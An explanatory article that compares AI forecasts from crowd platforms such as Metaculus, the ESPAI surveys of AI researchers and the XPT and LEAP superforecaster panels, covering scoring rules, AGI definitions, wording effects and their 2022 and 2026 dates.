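# Crowd platforms, AI researcher surveys and superforecaster panels compared on AI forecasts

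## Who makes these forecasts, and how does each source arrive at its number?

AI forecasts put probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the year by which machines could do any job that people do, or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Three kinds of source publish such numbers. Crowd platforms are websites where anyone may forecast. Researcher surveys are questionnaires sent to people who have published work on AI. Forecaster panels are recruited groups, usually paid, that often mix specialists with *superforecasters*, people who ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. The three sources have often disagreed about AI, on some dates by decades. They also differ in how they choose people, what they reward and how they combine many answers into one number.

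### Probabilities, dates and scores

A person or group is *well calibrated* if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply. Of all the events they give a 70% chance, for example, about seven in ten should happen. A single 70% forecast therefore has to be judged together with others like it, and it is not necessarily a mistake if the event doesn't happen.

A forecaster answers a question about when something will happen by spreading probability over the years. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2050. The median date is 2036, meaning that the person thinks the milestone is as likely as not to come after that year. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the probability, runs from 2030 to 2050, leaving a 25% chance that the milestone comes after 2050.

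Both terms also describe groups. If five people have median dates of 2029, 2031, 2035, 2048 and 2090, the group's median is 2035. If the last person switches to 2300, the median stays at 2035, but the average jumps from about 2047 to about 2089. An interquartile range across people measures how much they disagree, while one person's interquartile range measures how unsure that person is. People can therefore have similar median dates even when each of them is very unsure.

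Forecasts can be scored only after *resolution*, when the question is settled under rules written beforehand. On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, only administrators may resolve a question, and they treat the written criteria much as a court treats a contract. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and they annul it if the facts are clear but the question rested on a false assumption. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score.

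Two scoring rules recur in work on AI forecasts. The *Brier score* is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero for a yes-or-no question, and higher is better. Here are both for three forecasts of the same event:

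| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69 on each one, which is a useful baseline for comparing other scores.

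Both rules are *proper*, meaning forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, stating 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 60% worsens the expected score to 0.20, and stating 99% does about as badly. The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of moving from 99% to 99.9%, which gains a forecaster 0.009 if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it does not. For questions about dates or quantities, the platform takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer, so a narrow curve scores well in the right place but very badly in the wrong one.

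### Crowd platforms

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Users enter a probability, or a probability distribution for dates and quantities, and can change it until the question closes. The headline figure is the *community prediction*, which for yes-or-no questions is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 2.7 times as much as the 81st and about 19 times as much as the 50th. On a question with N forecasters, roughly √N new or revised forecasts (about ten in this example) are enough to shift the figure substantially.

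The weighting does not account for skill, so a newcomer's forecast from this morning outweighs one that the site's best forecaster made last month. The figure excludes bots' forecasts by default, and Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest. Metaculus used to publish a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, from a model that adjusted and weighted each user's forecasts individually, but retired it in November 2024.

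Old forecasts can still count for years on long-running questions. Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast if the forecaster doesn't renew it, but the default limit is a tenth of the question's lifetime. That is about five weeks for a question open for a year, and three years for one open for thirty, as a question about a distant milestone might be. During those three years, only the recency weights reduce the influence of people who have stopped paying attention.

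Metaculus forecasters don't stake money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their motives as annual accuracy rankings, tournament prizes and medals, along with the wish to be right and to contribute to a public resource. Until late 2023, the main reward was Metaculus points, which forecasters earned both for beating chance and for beating other users. Metaculus has since split these into two scores, both based on the log score. The Baseline score gives 0 for an answer of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The Peer score is the average gap between a person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If there are only two forecasters, one at 80% and one at 60%, and the event happens, the first gets +29 and the second −29. Both scores are averaged over the time a question is open, so an early correct forecast earns more than a late one.

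In tournaments, Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, so a total of 200 earns four times as much as 100. Forecasters with a negative total get nothing. When only the top one or two entrants win money, people are tempted to gamble on extreme answers, because a near miss pays no more than last place. Sharing the money more widely reduces that temptation. Metaculus considers its formula essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. Contest rules vary. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced a contest with a $10,000 prize pool that ranked entrants by their forecasts as of 17 January. Entrants could keep revising after that date, but those changes counted only toward Metaculus's general rankings.

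Forecasters receive none of these rewards until a question resolves. Someone who forecasts a milestone for the 2040s may wait twenty years for a score, so the rewards give only a weak incentive for accuracy on the long-range questions that attract the most attention, compared with questions about next year's benchmark results. Until then, a platform can offer the forecaster's record on other questions.

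Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket produce forecasts through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders who think the price is wrong can buy or sell, which moves the price, and they profit if they are right. Manifold works the same way but uses play money.

Hypermind, a French forecasting company, falls between these models. It recruits a crowd to answer a client's questions and divides a fixed cash prize among them according to their accuracy, so participants can win money without risking their own.

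### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with academic colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two. The 2022 survey covered people who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses. The October 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, and received 2,778 responses, about 15% of the researchers the team could reach.

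With such a response rate, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare characteristics known for everyone on the list, so they could not directly test whether researchers with strong views about the future of AI were more likely to reply.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person only part of it. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 specific tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. The question about machines that outperform humans at every task had 1,714 respondents, and the one about the automation of all occupations had 774. Half the sample estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, while the other half estimated the chance of reaching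 it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Either way, each answer consists of three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fits a curve through them, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two parameters control how soon it rises and how steeply. The team then averages the curves of all respondents year by year:

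F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published "50% date" is the year in which this average curve reaches one half, which need not be a date that anyone gave. If one respondent's curve is at 90% in 2040 and another's is at 10%, the average reaches 50% in 2040, although neither respondent would choose that year as a midpoint. A median of individual dates can give a different date because it ignores how far out the latest ones lie, while curves that stay low for centuries lower the average in every year. The gamma curve also assumes that the milestone will happen, since it always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never come.

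ESPAI does not reward respondents for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier surveys in the series paid for participation regardless of accuracy. Respondents also get no scores to learn from, and Grace and colleagues themselves caution that expertise in AI research is not the same as skill in forecasting. The survey does include far more working researchers than any panel. Its main practical weakness is that its figures change only when somebody runs another survey, whereas a community prediction can move within a day. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey.

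### Forecaster panels

The two superforecaster panels that matter most here come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

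The first panel was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other pages from the institute list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, because the tournament also covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and the institute recruited specialists in each field.

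Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team another team's arguments before the last revision. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions goes with particular views about the long run, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

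Many XPT questions concerned 2050 or 2100, when few participants could expect to collect a prize. For these the institute used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted another group's median forecast, and their reward depended on how close that prediction was to the actual median. If the other group is careful and trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict its median should be to work on the question itself. This method lets the organisers pay out within months.

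Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting a consensus, which can be wrong. Suppose a participant has good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects the other group to settle on 2%. The participant earns more by answering 2%, and the 10% is recorded only as a separate forecast that no money depends on. The method also doesn't penalize errors that both groups share. It can show that participants made an effort and understood one another's reasoning, but not that they were right about 2100.

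XPT forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the participants have not updated them since. The institute's second panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025, and its first three rounds, or waves, included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Its definition of an expert is wider than ESPAI's. The institute looked for people a government would be likely to consult, and the 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy.

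The experts who accepted differed somewhat from those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute therefore gives less weight to answers from over-represented groups. This made little difference to the results, but as with ESPAI, weighting can correct only for imbalances that have been measured.

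Each wave has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules and for the best written rationales. For quantities, panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the headline figure is usually the median of the group's 50th percentiles. The "median expert" in LEAP's reports therefore refers to the middle answer, which may come from a different person on each question. Where respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, the institute reports averages instead, because medians would not add up to 100%.

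Most LEAP questions resolve against outside data, but some resolve according to the panel's own opinions. In one, panellists predict what share of the panel will choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. Like reciprocal scoring, this rewards people for predicting what others will think, but in this case the others will form their opinions after seeing the events.

By June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had completed nine waves of LEAP, the latest of which is covered in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Most waves cover new topics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that a question from the first wave was not repeated until the eighth, so LEAP has much less evidence of people changing their minds than the number of surveys suggests. The panel's membership also changes. The number of experts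 who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by a further 4% before the third, so a change in the median can come partly from a change in who answered.

Several sources combine features of the three types. Metaculus picks Pro Forecasters from the users with the best records and hires them out to clients, so they are in effect a panel drawn from a crowd. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on public platforms. It publishes joint estimates, some of them on AI risk. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs an annual survey that is open to anyone, like a crowd platform, but collects answers in a single round, like a questionnaire.

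## Do the sources mean the same thing by AGI?

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and people mostly use it for AI with broadly human-level abilities. That is too vague to forecast, so each source has written its own definition, and these differ enough to move a forecast date by decades. Some definitions list tests that a single system has to pass, others compare machines with human workers, and a few let a person or a panel decide whether AGI has arrived.

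### The definitions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is about the first "weakly general" AI system, which must meet four requirements. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is which. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. It must match a 75th-percentile student on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

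The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a tougher Turing test, lasting two hours, in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. The same system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS collection at the first attempt.

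ESPAI defines its milestones by comparing machines with human workers and doesn't specify any tests. Grace and colleagues told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second milestone, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, the survey asked respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

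The XPT used several definitions, which Hadshar compares in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The main question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions well across many fields, handles interview-level APPS problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Another question asked how likely Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. A follow-up survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such a substitute would.

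LEAP's definition, from spring 2026, is the most recent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

| Question | What the AI must do | Physical work? | Cost limit | What counts as arrival |
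|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT maths, *Montezuma's Revenge* | No | None | Public announcement of a system that meets the criteria |
| Metaculus, general AI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test, model car, MMLU, APPS | Yes, one task | None | Public announcement of a system that meets the criteria |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | Feasibility |
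| ESPAI, full automation of labour | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | Feasibility |
| XPT, advanced AI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert questions, APPS, *Montezuma's Revenge* | No | None | Public knowledge of a tested system |
| XPT, Bostrom affirms AGI | Whatever Bostrom accepts | Up to him | Up to him | His statement |
| XPT follow-up, AGI | Replace human labour, or transform the world as much | Yes, for the first route | "Cheap" | Not specified |
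| LEAP, AGI | Beat 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks | No | Five times human cost | Commercial release, and most panellists agree |

### Where the strict definitions are strict

The definitions differ most clearly on robotics. A system that did all office work well but could not control a robot might satisfy LEAP's definition but not HLMI, which includes plumbing and surgery. It would also fail Metaculus' harder question, which requires assembling a model car. In early 2025, that requirement and the APPS score looked furthest from being met, so a forecaster could reasonably expect machines to automate most desk work years before the question resolves.

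ESPAI has the strictest cost requirement. A machine that could do every job at twice the cost of a human worker would not count as HLMI, but it would be well within LEAP's cost limit. Metaculus and the XPT's advanced AI question set no cost limit, so a laboratory could meet their criteria with a single, very expensive demonstration.

HLMI is also the strictest on breadth, since "every task" allows no exceptions. Under LEAP's definition, the machine can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but on the rest it must meet a higher human standard by outperforming a 90th-percentile professional. In a footnote to its results, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sounds stricter than the definition in its main text, because the best professionals may be far better than those at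 the 90th percentile.

Lists of tests are narrower, and they can be hard to pass for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The "weakly general" question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Developers train large models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model could be excellent at the maths and still break that rule. Benchmarks also fall out of use. By early 2025 most of the best models had no published APPS score, so somebody may have to run that test specially before Metaculus' administrators can judge the criterion.

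The definitions also require different degrees of public acknowledgement. ESPAI's milestones need no announcement, and full automation counts as soon as somebody could build the machines. LEAP requires a commercial product, so a system a company kept for its own staff would not count. Some prediction markets have resolved on announcements alone. In early 2025, traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket, while a Manifold market on whether AGI would arrive that year stood at 14%. Differences between the traders may explain part of the gap, but a company can also announce AGI for commercial reasons before most observers would accept the claim.

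Manifold's most prominent forecast, *AGI When?*, uses the narrowest definition. It feeds the countdown clock on the site's AI page and resolves to the year when an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, which is roughly one of the four requirements in Metaculus' harder question. The forecasting team Samotsvety has also defined AGI through a Turing test, but with a much stronger human opponent, someone in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Forecasters who agree completely about the future of AI could therefore give quite different dates for these two tests.

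### How wording moves ESPAI's dates

ESPAI offers the cleanest evidence on the effect of wording because it randomly assigned questions within one large sample of researchers. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. Earlier rounds also showed large gaps, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

This is hard to reconcile with the definitions. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues called the result surprising and did not claim to know the cause. They suggested that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, or that other parts of the questionnaire affected the answers.

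Respondents who dated HLMI first read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the full automation question had no such instruction. War, economic collapse or a ban on research could therefore delay the forecast date for full automation but not for HLMI, though this seems unlikely to account for a gap of seven decades. The difference in preceding questions seems a more promising explanation. Before they dated full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

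The two forecasts differ much less on very early arrival than at their medians. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast, even when the definition of HLMI is identical. Half the respondents gave dates for set probabilities (the *fixed-probabilities* version) and half gave probabilities for set periods (the *fixed-years* version). The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040, while the fixed-years group gave the same chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and using only one version could have made it seven years earlier or ten years later.

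Part of the explanation may be that the numbers in a question influence people's answers. A list of periods that runs to 50 years, for example, could suggest that 50 years is a sensible span to think about. The fixed-years version also never asks for a 50% date, whereas the other version asks each person to state it directly. If a respondent to the fixed-years version gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, the 50% date lies beyond any period the respondent considered and depends on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted.

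The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Because the effect is consistent, comparisons over time are safer, provided the mix of versions stays the same. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI sooner (in 34 years) than the combined sample did in 2022 (in 37 years).

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance their own field had made since they began working in it, then projected that progress forward at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This suggests that the late date for full automation reflects how the question was asked more than a settled view among researchers.

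### The XPT superforecasters' two answers

Superforecasters in the XPT also seemed to give very different forecasts depending on the question. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, but in the follow-up survey, from November 2022 to February 2023, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%.

Most of that difference could be reasonable. A program that converses convincingly, solves coding problems and plays an old video game can do far less than one that can replace nurses and electricians. A forecaster can expect the first by 2060 and still doubt the second will exist by 2070. Hadshar notes that participants evidently regarded advanced AI as easier to achieve.

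The Bostrom question is harder to explain. Superforecasters who took part in both stages gave a median 21% chance that he would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. The follow-up figure is lower, even though its deadline is twenty years later. Perhaps they thought Bostrom would accept as AGI a system that fell well short of replacing human labour. Some of the gap may also come from who answered, since at most 31 of these superforecasters forecast Bostrom's statement and 78 answered the follow-up. News is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during the follow-up period, which should have made AGI seem closer.

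Other answers in the follow-up survey are inconsistent with each other. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Among the experts, who came from several fields, the figures were 36% and 61%. Respondents seem to have found it easier to choose "agree" than to give a probability of at least 50%.

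The clearest error concerns economic growth. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. It also asked separately about growth of that size:

| Group | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

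Under the survey's definition these are the same event, which cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. Taking medians does not explain the result, because if everyone in a group had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the group's median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. Some people must have contradicted themselves, probably because they responded more to the phrase "transformative AI" than to the growth figure that defined it.

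The follow-up deserves less weight than the tournament because it offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with teammates, and participants completed it after months of forecasting. But discarding the 13% and treating 2060 as the superforecasters' date for AGI would be a mistake, because they gave that date for a system that passes four tests.

### When a panel decides

LEAP's definition of AGI is detailed, but nobody is likely to test a system on 90% of the tasks in every office job, so LEAP relies on its panel's judgement instead. Respondents estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens.

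The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will happen and a median year of 2050 if it does. This implies a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability, which assumes AGI happens, reaches 62.5%. Experts put that conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points gives a date of about 2057. This is approximate because each figure is a separate median. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall date must be later than 2047.

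A panel vote can settle a question that no official statistic could answer, but each forecast then combines a view about AI with a view about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045.

An earlier LEAP question had a more serious version of this problem. It described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the *rapid* scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also write prize-winning novels and complete years of research in months or less. Each scenario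 combines many abilities, so panellists have to choose the best overall match even if software advances much faster than robotics.

In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which scenario fits best. In 2025 respondents forecast what *percentage of panellists* would choose each one. Murphy and colleagues published the results on 10 November 2025. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, and used the 23% figure to argue that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

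Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the reported figures were expected vote shares and not probabilities. An election forecast shows the difference. A candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through three questions that the report had run together:

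- How likely is progress to be rapid?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid and 20% of the time, by mistake, if it had been slower. The expert's answer to the second question is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, even though the expert still gives rapid progress a 23% chance.

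For the third question, titotal imagined a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid and 13 if it had not. The best single answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, as it was here, the expert should give the probability-weighted average, about 21 votes, or 37%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the expert should give the more likely outcome, 13 votes, or 23%. (titotal's own results are slightly lower in both cases.) Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a survey. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it.

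The published 23% can't be converted back into a probability of rapid progress, because experts with different beliefs can arrive at the same answer. An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't, should answer 23%. So should an expert who gives it a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to choose the right scenario.

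The institute corrected the report within about three weeks. The revised text states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design on the grounds that a direct question about whether progress was "rapid" would have no agreed answer in 2030, so nobody could score it. He added that a researcher may learn more from a stubborn expert's forecast of what peers will say than from that expert's own opinion. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several questions.

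titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that one answer cannot separate an expert's view of AI from the expert's view of the panel. The proposed remedy was to ask for a direct probability first and add a question about the panel that can be scored. This seems right, and it would cost the survey little. The institute has used a clearer wording elsewhere. In a survey of economists and AI specialists that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, one question asked for the probability that a given scenario would be the panel's *most common* choice. LEAP's AGI question has a similar form, so its 80% really is a probability, although still a probability about a vote.

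The correction did not address Bouchard's other objection, that the slow scenario is already ambitious and respondents had no lower option. Metaculus forecasters, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, had a median of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot, although that question has more detailed criteria. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Respondents who expected stagnation could therefore choose "slow". But the label may have influenced what they regarded as normal progress, and the 28% combines people who expected the scenario as written with people who expected much less.

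### Which questions can be compared

Forecasts are safest to compare when the people making them were asked the same question. In the same months of 2022, the XPT's superforecasters and experts forecast when the same advanced AI system would arrive. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same AGI question in April and May 2026. ESPAI's HLMI results can also be compared across rounds, but not with its results for full automation.

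Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus' harder question and resolves by the same criteria, but the two sites display different statistics. Manifold shows an expected year, which is an average and so more sensitive than Metaculus' median to a small chance of a very late date. The market also has far fewer traders than the roughly 1,500 forecasters on the Metaculus question.

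The XPT's advanced AI question and the two Metaculus questions are the closest match between different types of source. Hadshar places the XPT question between the other two in difficulty, so XPT participants who shared the Metaculus crowd's outlook should have given a date between the crowd's two dates. This ranking is a judgement, since the XPT question requires the system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and the harder Metaculus question does not. Still, the XPT question looks easier overall than the harder Metaculus question because it leaves out the model car task, so a later XPT date would be hard to explain by differences in wording.

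HLMI and LEAP's AGI match less closely. Both compare machines with workers across the economy, but HLMI includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit, while LEAP requires a product on sale and a favourable vote. HLMI's extra conditions would make its date later, and LEAP's would do the same for AGI, but the size of each effect is unknown. ESPAI's two answer formats alone produced a gap of 17 years, so either a gap of that size or similar dates for HLMI and LEAP's AGI would be weak evidence of whether the forecasters agree.

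Full automation of labour is closest to the AGI definition in the XPT follow-up, because both require machines that can replace human workers generally. The two are roughly comparable at best, because the follow-up includes a second route to AGI and its answers were contradictory. Neither is comparable to a Metaculus date. The Bostrom question has no real counterpart in the other sources, and LEAP's 23% cannot be used as a probability of rapid progress.

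## How far apart are their dates for AGI?

The three kinds of source have given dates for AGI that are decades apart, and their order has changed over time. In October 2022 superforecasters gave much later dates than AI experts, who gave later dates than the Metaculus crowd. By 2026 superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on a date around 2050, while the Metaculus crowd expected a general AI system about twenty years sooner.

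### The October 2022 comparison

XPT participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022. Metaculus forecasters had two AGI questions open that day, so Hadshar could compare the groups at the same moment and on similar targets:

| Forecasters | Target | People | Median date | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | Weakly general AI | Not given | 2028 | Not given |
| Metaculus crowd | General AI | Not given | 2040 | Not given |
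| XPT AI experts | Advanced AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |
| XPT experts, all fields | Advanced AI | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| XPT superforecasters | Advanced AI | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |

The XPT's target was harder than one Metaculus target and easier than the other, so superforecasters who shared the crowd's outlook should have given a date between 2028 and 2040. Their median was 20 years after the end of that range.

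Wording does not explain the gap. The harder Metaculus question leaves out the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but this can't account for the difference, because the easier question includes the game and the crowd still expected a system to meet all of that question's criteria by 2028. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats the XPT and Metaculus definitions as identical, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it was.

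The evidence on AI experts is much weaker. Their median date for the harder question, 2046, was only six years later than the crowd's, and it came from nine answers, so one or two different participants could have moved it by years. The larger group of experts from all fields also gave 2046, which supports the date slightly.

Researchers outside the tournament were less sceptical than the superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that ESPAI respondents in 2022 dated HLMI to 2060, the same year that superforecasters gave for advanced AI, even though HLMI is a far higher bar than the four tests that advanced AI had to pass.

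Months of discussion did not bring the tournament's two groups together. Superforecasters converged on a late date, and the standard deviation of their median dates fell by 38% between the start and the end. The few AI experts moved further apart, with their standard deviation rising by 35%.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. Only five AI experts answered, and the 12 to 15 experts from all fields gave 3%, so the ninefold gap may depend heavily on which five answered. For 2050, superforecasters gave about 21% and AI experts about 46%. For 2100, they gave 75% and 87%. The two groups disagreed much less about whether AGI would come this century than about how soon.

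### The dates in 2026

The most recent panel figures come from LEAP's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Metaculus figures below date from mid-May to late July. ESPAI's latest published forecast dates are much older, from its 2023 round. Its organisers ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon".

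| Forecasters | Target | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd, mid-2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Metaculus crowd, mid-2026 | General AI | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Not given | 2047 | Not given |
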